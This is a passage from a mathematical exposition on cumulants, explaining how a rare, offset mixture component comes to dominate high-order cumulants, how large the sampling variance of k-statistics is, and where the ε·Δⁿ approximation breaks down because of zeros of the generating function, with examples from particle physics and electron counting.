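# Rare mixture components in high-order cumulants: the size of the signal and the variance of its estimates

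## Cumulants, mixtures and estimates from samples

The cumulants of a probability distribution are a sequence of numbers that summarise its position, spread and shape. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the later ones measure how the distribution departs from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. In physics, electronics and finance, nearly all observations sometimes come from one source, while a very small share come from another source whose values lie some distance away. The small share hardly changes the mean or the variance, but it can outweigh the rest of the distribution in a cumulant of high enough order, because the distance is raised to a power that grows with the order. High-order cumulants are also hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on how many of the rare observations the data happen to contain.

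### From moments to cumulants

Let X be a random quantity, such as the next reading of an instrument. Its n-th moment is the expected value of Xⁿ, written E[Xⁿ]. Its n-th central moment is μₙ = E[(X − μ)ⁿ], where μ = E[X] is the mean. The variance is μ₂, and its square root is the standard deviation.

The moment generating function collects all the moments in one power series:

M(t) = E[exp(tX)] = 1 + E[X]·t + E[X²]·t²/2! + E[X³]·t³/3! + …

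The n-th derivative of M at t = 0 is the n-th moment. The cumulant generating function is K(t) = log M(t), and its n-th derivative at t = 0 is the n-th cumulant, κₙ. For some heavy-tailed distributions M(t) is infinite, so MathWorld's *Cumulant* starts from E[exp(itX)], which always exists and gives the same cumulants up to any order for which the moments are finite.

In terms of central moments the first four are:

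κ₁ = μ
κ₂ = μ₂
κ₃ = μ₃
κ₄ = μ₄ − 3μ₂²

The subtraction in the fourth cumulant comes from the logarithm. For a distribution with mean zero, M(t) = 1 + μ₂t²/2 + μ₃t³/6 + μ₄t⁴/24 + …, and log(1 + u) = u − u²/2 + …. The coefficient of t⁴ in log M(t) is therefore μ₄/24 − μ₂²/8, where the first term comes from u and the second from −u²/2. Multiplying by 4! = 24 gives μ₄ − 3μ₂². Each higher cumulant is likewise the central moment of its own order, corrected by products of lower ones. For example, the fifth is μ₅ − 10μ₂μ₃.

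A positive κ₃ usually goes with a long right tail, and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are relative to a Gaussian's. Higher cumulants are hard to interpret intuitively, and Cosma Shalizi writes in *Cumulants, and Cumulant Generating Functions* (2024) that he has no feeling for what even the fourth measures, or any higher one, despite having used them in several papers. Cumulants are useful because of how they behave under simple operations. The Danish astronomer and actuary Thorvald Nicolai Thiele introduced them in 1889 as "half-invariants" and found the logarithmic definition ten years later, according to Hald's *T.N. Thiele's Contributions to Statistics* (1979).

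### Sums, units and the Gaussian

If X and Y are independent, the expected value of exp(t(X + Y)) is the product of the two separate expected values. The generating functions M multiply, their logarithms add, and so

κₙ(X + Y) = κₙ(X) + κₙ(Y)

at every order n. Central moments lose this property from the fourth order on. MathWorld gives μ₄(X + Y) = μ₄(X) + 6μ₂(X)μ₂(Y) + μ₄(Y), with a cross term in the middle. The correction in κ₄ cancels it, because −3 times the square of μ₂(X) + μ₂(Y) contains −6μ₂(X)μ₂(Y).

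A change of units multiplies the n-th cumulant by the n-th power of the conversion factor. For n ≥ 2, κₙ(aX + b) = aⁿκₙ(X), and the constant b affects only the mean. Switching from volts to millivolts, for example, makes the fourth cumulant 10¹² times larger. To remove this dependence on units, statisticians often divide κₙ by the n-th power of the standard deviation, which gives the skewness at n = 3 and the excess kurtosis at n = 4.

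For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance μ₂, K(t) = μt + μ₂t²/2. This is a quadratic, so its third and all later derivatives are zero: a Gaussian has no cumulants above the second. Its central moments do not vanish in the same way. The fourth is 3μ₂² and the sixth is 15μ₂³, and anyone looking for a small disturbance in a high moment would first have to subtract these large and uninteresting amounts. No other distribution has vanishing cumulants at every order from the third up, so a nonzero value at any of them rules out a Gaussian. (For counts the natural baseline is the Poisson distribution, and physicists use a variant, the factorial cumulant, that vanishes for it from the second order on.)

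No other combination of moments adds as neatly as cumulants and is easier to interpret. *A Characterization of the Cumulants as Continuous Moment-Based Statistics* (de la Cerda, 2026) proves that any quantity that depends continuously on finitely many moments and adds for independent sums must be a weighted sum of cumulants. The result also follows from a more general theorem in *What Are Cumulants?* (Mattner, 1999), which shows that if the quantity must also respond consistently to changes of scale, it can only be a constant multiple of a single cumulant.

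### Sums and mixtures

Two sources can combine as a sum or as a mixture. In a sum, both sources contribute to every observation, as when a microphone picks up a voice and the hum of a fan. In a mixture, each observation comes from only one source, as when an inspector measures bolts one at a time from a box filled by two machines.

Suppose a mixture takes each observation from source B with probability ε and from source A otherwise. Averaging over the choice of source gives

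M(t) = (1 − ε)·M_A(t) + ε·M_B(t).

The moments E[Xⁿ] are then weighted averages of the two sources' moments. *Strongly Intensive Cumulants* (2015), a paper on measures of fluctuation, compares this to the way cumulants add when independent quantities are summed. Cumulants have no equally simple rule for mixtures, because the logarithm of a weighted average is not the weighted average of the logarithms. The difference depends on how far apart the sources lie.

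The sum of two independent Gaussian variables and a mixture of their distributions can have the same first three cumulants but different fourth cumulants. Let A and B be independent Gaussians with variance 1 and means −1 and +1. Their sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, so its third and fourth cumulants are zero. An even mixture of the two also has mean 0 and variance 2, with 1 from the variance within each source and 1 from the distance between their means. The mixture's third cumulant is zero by symmetry, but its fourth moment is 10, so κ₄ = 10 − 3·2² = −2. This value comes entirely from the mixing, because each source's fourth cumulant is zero.

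### One reading in ten thousand

A mixture can also be very uneven. For example, an instrument might return 10,000 readings, of which 9,999 scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and one lies near 10. A histogram would show a bell shape, a long gap, and one mark far to the right.

The bulk is the component that produces nearly all the readings, with weight 1 − ε and standard deviation σ. The rare component has the small weight ε, and its mean lies a distance Δ, the offset, from the mean of the bulk. In standard deviations of the bulk, this distance is z = Δ/σ. The order of a cumulant is n, and the number of readings is N. For example, suppose ε = 0.0001, Δ = 10 and σ = 1, so that z = 10, and N = 10,000. The expected rare count, Nε, is then 1. This is an average over many samples, so another 10,000 readings from the same instrument might include no rare readings, or three.

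If the rare readings have the same variance as the bulk, the mean of the whole distribution is εΔ = 0.001 and its variance is σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ², or about 1.01. The rare component shifts the mean by a thousandth of a standard deviation and raises the variance by one percent.

At z = 10, the odd reading is obvious from a glance down the list, so no cumulant is needed to find it. At z = 2, about 230 of the bulk readings would also lie above 2 by ordinary scatter, and inspecting single values could not identify the one from the second component. Any evidence of that component has to come from the shape of the whole distribution.

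### Estimating a cumulant

The cumulants above are properties of the distribution, but an experimenter has only a sample. The obvious procedure, the plug-in estimate, is to average the n-th powers of the readings to get the sample moments, then insert these into the formula for the cumulant.

Plug-in estimates of cumulants are generally biased from the second order on, meaning that their average over many samples differs from the true value. Sample moments are unbiased, but cumulants contain products of moments, and the product of two estimates from the same data does not, on average, equal the product of the true values. The plug-in estimate of the variance averages (N − 1)/N of the true variance, because it measures deviations from the sample's own mean, which is slightly closer to the readings than the true mean is.

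The k-statistic corrects this. Smith (2020), in *A Tutorial on Multivariate k-Statistics and their Computation*, builds it by adjusting the coefficients of the products of sample moments until the bias at each order disappears. At second order the whole adjustment is the familiar factor N/(N − 1). At fourth order, with m₂ and m₄ for the central moments of the sample, *Ready-to-Use Unbiased Estimators for Multivariate Cumulants* (2019) gives a formula equivalent to

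k₄ = N²·[(N + 1)·m₄ − 3(N − 1)·m₂²] / [(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3)].

Ronald Fisher worked out the general rules for constructing these estimators in *Moments and Product Moments of Sampling Distributions* (1929). According to MathWorld's *k-Statistic*, the k-statistic of each order is the only unbiased estimator that treats all readings alike, and no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. With 10,000 readings the correction is slight, since the coefficients in k₄ differ from the plug-in values of 1 and 3 by less than 0.1%.

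Scatter from sample to sample is a much bigger problem than bias. The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over many samples of the same size. For the sample mean, it is the standard deviation of a single reading divided by √N, which is 0.01 for the instrument above. The relative error is the standard error divided by the true value. The true mean for that instrument is 0.001, so the relative error is 10, and an experimenter who found a sample mean of 0.001 could not tell whether the true mean differs from zero.

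The second order does better and still fails to expose the rare component. The squared standard error of k₂ is

κ₄/N + 2κ₂²/(N − 1),

which comes to a standard error of about 0.017 here, because κ₄ for this distribution is close to 1. As an estimate of the total variance, 1.01, that is respectable, with a relative error under two percent. The rare component's share of the variance is only 0.01, though, and a discrepancy of that size falls well within the scatter. The formula also shows that the precision of a second-order estimate depends on a fourth-order cumulant, one to which rare and distant readings contribute heavily.

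### Two questions about a rare component

For a mixture of two Gaussians, the complete sequence of cumulants determines the distribution. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a paper on privacy auditing, derives this from the fact that M(t) is finite around t = 0. In principle, the cumulants therefore determine ε and Δ, however small the rare component is. The difficulty of recovering them depends on the order at which the rare component's effect becomes large enough to matter.

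A construction in Mattner shows how late that can be. For any order r and any positive number c, it places a weight of c/Δʳ at distance Δ from zero and the remaining weight at zero. As Δ grows, every cumulant below order r approaches zero and the r-th approaches c. With r = 4 and c = 1, a distance of 10 requires a weight of one in 10,000, as in the instrument example. A distance of 100 requires one in 100 million, which adds only 0.0001 to the variance but still produces a fourth cumulant of almost exactly 1.

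Mattner's bulk is a single point, so it has no cumulants that could match those of the rare component. A real bulk has cumulants of its own, and they may also grow with the order. At what order n does the rare component's contribution, roughly ε·Δⁿ, first exceed that of the bulk?

A sample of realistic size may not show an effect that the distribution has. According to Hald, Thiele remarked in 1889 that estimates of the higher cumulants have a relatively large variance. Mattner's construction with Δ = 100 is an extreme example. Only about one in 10,000 samples of 10,000 readings each would contain a rare reading. In all the other samples, every reading would be zero, so k₄ would be exactly zero even though the distribution's fourth cumulant is 1.

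## How a rare component enters each cumulant, and when it overtakes the bulk

### A shifted copy of the bulk

The easiest case to work out is a rare component with the same shape as the bulk. Let Y be a bulk reading. Let B be a Bernoulli variable, meaning one that takes only the values 0 and 1, which is independent of Y and equals 1 with probability ε. The instrument returns

X = Y + ΔB.

If B = 0, the reading comes from the bulk. If B = 1, it has the same scatter but lies Δ further along. The distribution of X is a mixture with weights 1 − ε and ε, but X is also a sum of two independent variables, so its cumulants are the sums of theirs. The moment generating function of ΔB is 1 − ε + ε·exp(Δt), which gives

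K(t) = K_Y(t) + log(1 − ε + ε·exp(Δt)).

Multiplying a variable by Δ multiplies its n-th cumulant by Δⁿ, and therefore

κₙ(X) = κₙ(Y) + Δⁿ·κₙ(B).

This is exact at every order. The first four cumulants of B are

κ₁(B) = ε
κ₂(B) = ε(1 − ε)
κ₃(B) = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)
κ₄(B) = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 6ε + 6ε²)

and all of them are close to ε when ε is small. To see why, write the cumulant generating function of B as log(1 + u) with u = ε(exp(s) − 1), and expand it as u − u²/2 + …. Every derivative of exp(s) at s = 0 equals 1, so the term u contributes exactly ε at every order. The term −u²/2 subtracts (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)ε², which is 7ε² at order 4. That correction doubles with each order and eventually ruins the approximation, but for ε = 10⁻⁶ it is still only about one part in 8,000 at order 8. As long as it stays small,

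κₙ(X) ≈ κₙ(Y) + ε·Δⁿ.

Bzdak, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Large proton cumulants from the superposition of ordinary multiplicity distributions*, derived the same rule for the factorial cumulants of proton counts in nuclear collisions, assuming that a small share of the collisions belongs to a separate class. This rare class produces fewer protons than the main one, so Δ is negative and the contributions to successive cumulants alternate in sign. They also note that where the rare class dominates, each cumulant is about Δ times the one before, regardless of ε.

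For ε = 10⁻⁶ and z = 10, the rule gives these contributions, in units of σⁿ, next to the cumulants of a Gaussian bulk:

| Order n | Rare component, ε·zⁿ | Gaussian bulk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 |

The component raises the variance by one part in ten thousand. Each further step of two orders multiplies its contribution by z² = 100.

The factor Δⁿ arises because cumulants are derivatives of K at t = 0. At a fixed imaginary argument, t = iθ, K hardly changes with Δ, because exp(iθΔ) has absolute value 1 however large Δ is. The term log(1 − ε + ε·exp(iθΔ)) therefore never much exceeds 2ε in absolute value. Ślęzak (2025), in *Codifference as a measure of dispersion and dependence for mixture models*, uses this bound to define a measure of spread for symmetric variables, −(2/θ²)·log E[exp(iθX)], which equals the variance when X is Gaussian.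 As the rare readings move towards infinity, this measure approaches the bulk's value plus about 2ε/θ², while the variance grows without limit.

### Rare components of other shapes

Real rare components seldom copy the bulk. Let M_Y(t) and M_R(t) be the moment generating functions of the bulk and of a rare component of any shape. Taking M_Y out of the weighted average gives

K(t) = K_Y(t) + log(1 − ε + ε·M_R(t)/M_Y(t)).

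For small ε, the logarithm is approximately ε·(M_R(t)/M_Y(t) − 1). To first order in ε, the rare component therefore changes κₙ by ε times the n-th derivative of M_R/M_Y at t = 0. For a shifted copy, the ratio is exp(Δt) and its n-th derivative there is Δⁿ, as before.

When each rare reading is a bulk reading plus an independent random displacement D, the ratio is the moment generating function of D, so the contribution is ε·E[Dⁿ]. If D varies, its larger values contribute relatively more as the order rises.

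Pileup in particle detectors comes close to this case. In a fixed-target experiment, a beam strikes a stationary target, and two collisions sometimes happen so close together that the detector records them as a single event. According to *Pileup corrections on higher-order cumulants* (2020), such events are rare enough to be negligible for most measurements but strongly enhance the fourth-order cumulant in central (nearly head-on) collisions. In the simplest picture, the recorded number of particles is the sum of the counts from the two collisions, so D is itself a complete count. If the count from each collision follows a Poisson distribution with mean 40 and one event in 10,000 is a pileup, the pileups add 0.004 to the mean, 0.16 to the variance and about 296 to the fourth cumulant, all of which would be 40 without them.

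Adding a displacement can only widen a distribution, so a rare component narrower than the bulk needs another calculation. Take a Gaussian bulk with mean 0 and σ = 1, and let every rare reading equal the same number x. The ratio of generating functions is now exp(tx − t²/2). As Yu and Zadik (2026), in *Stable Algorithms Lower Bounds for Estimation*, recall in one of their proofs, this expands as

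exp(tx − t²/2) = Σ Heₙ(x)·tⁿ/n!,

where the Heₙ are the Hermite polynomials, a standard family that begins He₁ = x, He₂ = x² − 1, He₃ = x³ − 3x and He₄ = x⁴ − 6x² + 3. The contribution to the n-th cumulant is therefore ε·Heₙ(x). If the rare readings vary, it is ε times the average of Heₙ over them. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives that average for a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1: it is exactly μⁿ. This recovers the rule for a shifted copy.

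At x = 10, the fourth polynomial equals 9,403, so a spike contributes 6% less than the 10,000 from a shifted copy of the bulk with the same offset. At order 8, it contributes 26% less. Closer to the bulk, even the sign of the contribution depends on the rare component's shape. At x = 2, the fourth polynomial gives −5 for a spike, while a shifted copy gives +16.

Robust statistics calls this kind of response an influence function. *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) defines it as the change in a quantity, divided by ε, when a vanishingly small share ε of the probability moves to the point x. For the standard deviation of a standard Gaussian, the paper gives (x² − 1)/2. The influence function of the variance is twice that, x² − 1, which is He₂(x). For the n-th cumulant at a standard Gaussian it is Heₙ(x), which grows like xⁿ for distant readings. *The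 Statistical Compass* (2026) treats an influence function with no upper limit as a sign that a quantity is sensitive to extreme observations. By that standard all cumulants are sensitive, and their sensitivity increases with order.

For a bulk of any shape, let dₖ be the k-th cumulant of the rare component minus that of the bulk, so that d₁ = Δ. To first order in ε, the fourth cumulant gains

ε·(Δ⁴ + 6Δ²d₂ + 4Δd₃ + 3d₂² + d₄).

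Bzdak and colleagues give the corresponding expressions up to order 6 without assuming small ε. The first term dominates when the offset Δ is large compared with the widths of both components. For two Gaussians with different variances, the leading correction relative to Δⁿ is n(n − 1)d₂/(2Δ²), so the offset must be larger at higher orders for the same accuracy.

The cumulants can also be computed without expanding in ε. *Expected Cumulants and Correlations for Continuous Mixture Variables*, which documents software for simulating mixtures, takes the weighted average of the components' raw moments and converts the result into cumulants up to order 6. From the third order on, however, its formulas use raw moments instead of central moments, so they hold only for a mixture whose overall mean is zero.

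### A rare component with the same mean

A rare component can have the same mean as the bulk but a larger spread. John Tukey made one such case famous in a 1960 paper on contaminated distributions. Most readings come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and a share ε comes from a Gaussian with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. Statisticians call this mixture a contaminated normal.

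A reading from the wide component has variance 9, so it is distributed as a bulk reading plus an independent Gaussian displacement D with mean 0 and variance 8. The odd moments of D are zero, so the wide component contributes only to the even-order cumulants. The even moments are E[D²] = 8, E[D⁴] = 3·8² = 192 and E[D⁶] = 15·8³ = 7,680. With ε = 0.01, the first-order contributions to the second, fourth and sixth cumulants are 0.08, 1.92 and 76.8.

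An exact calculation gives nearly the same values. Gerstenberger and Vogel list the second moment of the mixture as 9ε + 1 − ε and the fourth as 243ε + 3(1 − ε), which equal 1.08 and 5.40 at ε = 0.01. The fourth cumulant is therefore 5.40 − 3·1.08² ≈ 1.90, and dividing it by the square of the variance gives an excess kurtosis of about 1.6. The sixth cumulant is about 74.5. The wide component raises the variance by only 8%, but without it every cumulant above the second would be zero.

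The contamination would be hard to see in a histogram. Among 1,000 readings, about six would lie more than 3 from the mean, compared with about three for an uncontaminated Gaussian. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with recognising that departures from normality too slight to detect can seriously damage standard procedures. The standard deviation is an example, since its precision, like that of the variance, depends on the fourth cumulant. According to Gerstenberger and Vogel, a contamination of 0.8% raises the standard deviation by 3% and the large-sample variance of its estimate by 78%. They calculate that the mean deviation, the average distance of the readings from their median, is as efficient as the standard deviation when ε is only 0.00175.

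### The overtaking order for four kinds of bulk

How soon the rare component overtakes the bulk depends on how quickly the bulk's own cumulants grow. For a Gaussian there is nothing to overtake from order 3 on, so any shifted copy with ε below one half contributes more than the bulk at that order, however small ε and Δ are. (For the contaminated normal, whose third cumulant is zero by symmetry, the overtaking order is 4.)

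Exceeding zero is a weak requirement. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and z = 10, the third cumulant is only 0.001σ³. A more useful benchmark is the order at which the contribution reaches σⁿ, which means solving ε·zⁿ = 1:

n = log(1/ε)/log z.

For ε = 10⁻⁶, ε·zⁿ reaches 1 at order 6 when z = 10 and between orders 12 and 13 when z = 3. When z = 2, it reaches 1 at about order 20, but by then the approximation κₙ(B) ≈ ε has broken down because 2ⁿε is no longer small. If z is 1 or less, ε·zⁿ never reaches 1.

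An exponential bulk puts up much more resistance. The exponential distribution is a common model for waiting times. Its density is exp(−x/b)/b for positive x, with a scale b that is both its mean and its standard deviation. Its moment generating function is 1/(1 − bt), so K(t) = −log(1 − bt) and

κₙ = (n − 1)!·bⁿ.

The factorial eventually grows faster than any power, so the rare component has a limited range of orders in which to overtake. Suppose that ε = 10⁻⁴ and Δ = 15b. In units of bⁿ, the two contributions are:

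| Order n | Rare component, ε·15ⁿ | Exponential bulk, (n − 1)! | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0225 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 76 | 24 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 120 | 9.5 |

The rare component overtakes the bulk at order 5. At order 4 it supplies nearly half of the total cumulant, and the total is 84% higher than an exactly exponential bulk alone would give.

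A uniform bulk of width w has no tails, yet its high even cumulants grow factorially in size. Its odd cumulants vanish by symmetry from order 3 on, so a shifted copy overtakes it at order 3, as with the Gaussian. Its even cumulants are wⁿBₙ/n, where the Bₙ are the Bernoulli numbers. In units of wⁿ, they shrink in size from 0.083 at order 2 to 0.0040 at order 6 and then grow, reaching −0.021 at order 12 and about −26 at order 20. For high even orders their size is approximately 2(n − 1)!·(w/2π)ⁿ, the same factorial growth as for an exponential bulk of scale w/2π.

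This growth can hide a rare component that is obvious in the data. Suppose the rare component, with ε = 10⁻⁴, is a copy of the uniform bulk shifted by its full width w, so that every rare reading lies outside the bulk's range. Since Δ = w, the contribution ε·Δⁿ is 0.0001 at every order, in units of wⁿ. The bulk's smallest even cumulant, at order 6, is 40 times larger, so the rare component never overtakes the bulk at an even order. If the shift is 2w instead, the first even order at which the rare component overtakes the bulk is 6, where it contributes 0.0064 against the bulk's 0.0040.

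All cumulants of a Poisson distribution equal its mean, λ. A rare component that adds Δ counts therefore overtakes when ε·Δⁿ exceeds λ, which happens at the first whole order above

n = log(λ/ε)/log Δ,

provided that Δ is greater than 1. With λ = 5, Δ = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the contribution is 1 at order 4 and 10 at order 5, so the overtaking order is 5. Factorial cumulants remove even this constant background from order 2 on, and Bzdak and colleagues show that a rare component that is itself Poisson, with a mean Δ higher or lower, adds approximately ε·Δⁿ to them.

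### Comparison with the bulk's own tail

In the exponential example, moving from order n to order n + 1 multiplies the ratio of the two contributions by Δ/(nb). The ratio therefore rises while n is below Δ/b and falls afterwards. By Stirling's approximation for factorials, its largest value, at n close to Δ/b, is about

ε·exp(Δ/b)·√(Δ/(2πb)).

If this is less than 1, the rare component never overtakes the bulk, so ε must be greater than about exp(−Δ/b)·√(2πb/Δ) for it to overtake at some order. The first factor, exp(−Δ/b), is exactly the probability that a bulk reading exceeds Δ, and the square root changes slowly.

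For Δ = 15b, the probability of a bulk reading beyond Δ is 3.1·10⁻⁷, and the smallest ε at which the rare component can overtake the bulk is 2.0·10⁻⁷. The example's share of 10⁻⁴ is about 500 times that minimum, so it overtakes as early as order 5. A share of 10⁻⁷ at the same offset would never overtake the bulk. It would come closest at orders 15 and 16, where it would contribute half as much as the bulk.

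The raw moments of a Gaussian, as opposed to its cumulants, obey a similar condition. For even n the bulk's moment is σⁿ times 1·3·5·…·(n − 1). Let all the rare readings lie exactly at Δ, so that they contribute ε·Δⁿ. Raising the order by two multiplies the ratio of the contributions by z²/(n + 1), and the ratio is largest when n is about z². At that order it is approximately ε·exp(z²/2)/√2, so the rare component can overtake only if

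ε > √2·exp(−z²/2).

The probability that a Gaussian reading lies beyond z on either side falls off with the same exponential, exp(−z²/2), multiplied by roughly 0.8/z. At z = 5 this probability is 5.7·10⁻⁷, and the smallest ε that can overtake the bulk is 5.3·10⁻⁶, about nine times larger. That difference is modest compared with the drop in exp(−z²/2) between z = 5 and z = 6, which is a factor of about 250.

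For raw moments, one half of the condition holds exactly for every bulk. Any bulk reading at least Δ from zero has |Y|ⁿ ≥ Δⁿ, so the bulk's average of |Y|ⁿ is at least Δⁿ times the probability of such a reading (Markov's inequality applied to the n-th power). If ε·Δⁿ exceeds that average, then ε must exceed that probability.

The smallest share ε that can overtake the bulk in the moments is the minimum of E[|Y|ⁿ]/Δⁿ over all orders n. *moment v chernoff* (2018), a worked exercise in probability theory, proves that this minimum is never larger than the Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on a tail probability that uses E[exp(t|Y|)] in place of E[|Y|ⁿ]. A share above the Chernoff bound, which is about 7.5·10⁻⁶ for the Gaussian at z = 5, is therefore enough to overtake at some order. A share below the tail probability is too small to overtake at any order.

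The tail probability appears in the condition because the bulk's n-th moment comes increasingly from its tail as n grows. Each reading counts in proportion to its n-th power, which favours distant readings, but distant readings are scarce. For a Gaussian, the product xⁿ·exp(−x²/(2σ²)) is largest at x = √n·σ, so the fourth moment comes mostly from readings around 2σ and the 25th absolute moment from readings around 5σ. For an exponential bulk, the corresponding distance is nb, which grows faster with n.

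Low orders favor the bulk because many of its readings lie closer to the center than Δ. Very high orders also favor it, because a few of its readings lie beyond Δ and each counts for more than a rare reading. The rare component's contribution is largest relative to the bulk's at an intermediate order n, where the readings that make up the bulk's moment lie near Δ. Bulk and rare readings then each carry a weight of about Δⁿ, so whichever source produces more readings near Δ contributes more.

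This also explains why the spread of the rare component matters. A shifted copy of a Gaussian bulk has a tail that is always heavier than the bulk's far enough out. With z = 2 and ε = 10⁻⁴, a rare component concentrated exactly at 2σ never overtakes the bulk in the even moments, because about 2% of bulk readings lie beyond 2σ on the same side. A shifted copy with the same weight and offset does overtake the bulk, but only from the 30th moment on. This copy is denser than the bulk beyond about 5.6σ, and moments of that order depend on readings close to that distance.

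Cumulants can depart from the condition in either direction. A component outside the uniform bulk's range overtakes the bulk at order 10 in the raw moments, but the bulk's even cumulants hide it. The difference arises because cumulants are derived from log M(t). The uniform distribution's M(t) is zero at t = ±2πi/w, so log M(t) is infinite there, and this makes the cumulants grow factorially even though the distribution has no tail.

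When the bulk is Gaussian or Poisson, a rare component can overtake it in the high-order cumulants even when the component lies within the bulk's usual range. Suppose a Poisson bulk has mean 100 and one reading in a million carries 10 extra counts. About one bulk reading in six lies at least that far above the mean, yet the rare component overtakes the bulk at order 9. With a Gaussian bulk, it would do so at order 3. This happens because the products of lower moments in the formula for a cumulant cancel the bulk's large high moments, completely for a Gaussian and almost completely for a Poisson distribution. The distribution's true moments cancel this way, but in a finite sample the high moments fluctuate and leave a remainder that can be far larger than the rare component's contribution of about ε·Δⁿ.

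## Where the rule fails: very high orders and electron counting

### The second-order term

The rule ε·Δⁿ replaces every cumulant of the 0/1 variable B with ε, which is only the first term of a series. Carrying the expansion of B's cumulant generating function one term further than before gives

κₙ(B) = ε − (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)ε² + (3ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1)ε³ − …

The second term is as large as the first when 2ⁿ⁻¹ is about 1/ε, that is, near the order

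n = 1 + log₂(1/ε).

This order is 7.6 for ε = 0.01, 14.3 for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 20.9 for ε = 10⁻⁶. Three orders lower, the second term is only about an eighth of the first. The offset Δ does not affect where the rule fails, because every term of the series has the same factor Δⁿ.

For ε = 0.0033 the formula gives 9.2, and the rule does break down between orders 9 and 10:

κ₉(B) = 0.00330 − 0.00278 + 0.00022 − 0.00001 ≈ 0.0007
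κ₁₀(B) = 0.00330 − 0.00556 + 0.00067 − 0.00002 ≈ −0.0016

The rule gives 0.0033 for both. At order 10 even the sign is wrong, which is why the pattern in a model of proton counts with this ε fails at that order.

At higher orders the series is still correct but explains little. At order 15, the second and third terms are −0.178 and +0.171, and the cumulant is −0.033, a small remainder left after large terms nearly cancel. Its size and sign are easier to understand from the zeros of the generating function.

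### Zeros of the generating function

For a bulk and a shifted copy of it, the moment generating function is

M(t) = M_Y(t)·(1 − ε + ε·exp(Δt)).

The factor in brackets is positive for every real t. For complex t it is zero wherever exp(Δt) = −(1 − ε)/ε, and the solutions nearest to the origin are

t = [log((1 − ε)/ε) ± iπ]/Δ.

Multiplying a distribution by exp(tx) gives more weight to large values of x. At t = log((1 − ε)/ε)/Δ, the extra weight exactly offsets the rarity of the second component, so the two terms in the bracket are equal. Adding ±iπ/Δ to this t reverses the sign of the rare term, so the two terms cancel. Further zeros have the same real part and imaginary parts ±3π/Δ, ±5π/Δ and so on.

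Cumulants are derivatives of log M(t) at t = 0, and log M(t) is infinite at each zero. A zero at t₀ adds the term log(1 − t/t₀) to log M(t). Since log(1 − t/t₀) = −t/t₀ − t²/(2t₀²) − t³/(3t₀³) − …, this term contributes −(n − 1)!/t₀ⁿ to the n-th cumulant. The zeros nearest to the origin have the smallest |t₀| and therefore dominate at high orders. Write r for the distance of the nearest pair from the origin and φ for its angle from the positive real axis. Adding the contributions of the pair gives

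κₙ ≈ −2(n − 1)!·cos(nφ)/rⁿ.

In *Factorial cumulants reveal interactions in counting statistics*, Kambly, Flindt and Büttiker (2011) derive this formula for electron counts. The generating function of a Gaussian bulk is an exponential, so it has no zeros. From order 3 on, the formula therefore describes the whole mixture.

For ε = 0.0033 and Δ = 1, the nearest zeros are 5.71 ± 3.14i, so r = 6.52 and φ = 0.503 radians, or about 29 degrees. The formula then compares with the exact cumulants as follows:

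| Order n | Rule | Exact κₙ(B) | Nearest pair of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0033 | 0.0032 | 0.0028 |
| 6 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 | 0.0031 |
| 8 | 0.0033 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 9 | 0.0033 | 0.00074 | 0.00070 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | −0.00162 | −0.00164 |
| 12 | 0.0033 | −0.0132 | −0.0132 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | −0.0326 | −0.0327 |

The rule is more accurate at order 4, and the approximation from the zeros is more accurate from order 6 on. With only the nearest pair of zeros, that approximation is off by about 5% at order 9 and 1% at order 10. Including the more distant pairs removes the difference.

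The factor (n − 1)!/rⁿ shrinks until n is close to r and then grows without limit. The factor cos(nφ) changes sign every π/φ orders, or about every six orders here. The cumulants are negative from order 10 to 15 and positive from 16 to 21. At order 20 the cumulant is about 10, roughly 3,100 times the value from the rule.

The rule becomes exact as ε approaches zero at any fixed order, but for any fixed ε it fails once the order is high enough. In *Counting statistics of transport through Coulomb blockade nanostructures*, Flindt, Novotný and colleagues (2010) found the same kind of failure in a model of a quantum dot, a semiconductor island so small that it holds only one extra electron at a time. An electron on one of the dot's two energy levels leaves easily. An electron on the other level leaves at a rate smaller by a factor x and blocks the current until it goes. A standard approximation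 for small x works up to about order 10 when x = 0.001 but fails from order 4 on when x = 0.01. The approximation places a single singularity on the real axis, whereas the exact calculation has a pair with imaginary parts of about ±2√x. At x = 0.01 these are about ±0.2, much larger in size than x itself.

The zeros also change the comparison with an exponential bulk of scale b. The bulk's cumulants, (n − 1)!·bⁿ, come from the point t = 1/b, where the exponential's generating function is infinite. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and Δ = 15b, the nearest zeros are closer, at a distance of 0.65/b, and contribute up to 2(n − 1)!·(1.54b)ⁿ. The rare component's contribution relative to the bulk's therefore does not peak around order 15 and then shrink, as the rule predicts. At order 20 it is about −11,000 times the bulk's, where the rule gives +270. The bulk dominates at very high orders only if the zeros lie further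 out than 1/b, which requires ε to be smaller than roughly exp(−Δ/b). That is close to the condition for the rare component never to exceed the bulk at any order.

### Fifteen cumulants of an electron current

In *Universal oscillations in counting statistics*, Flindt, Fricke and colleagues (2009) showed that high cumulants grow factorially and change sign for nearly any random process whose cumulant generating function has singularities, not just for mixtures with rare components. The Poisson distribution is an exception because its generating function has no zeros. They also measured the effect.

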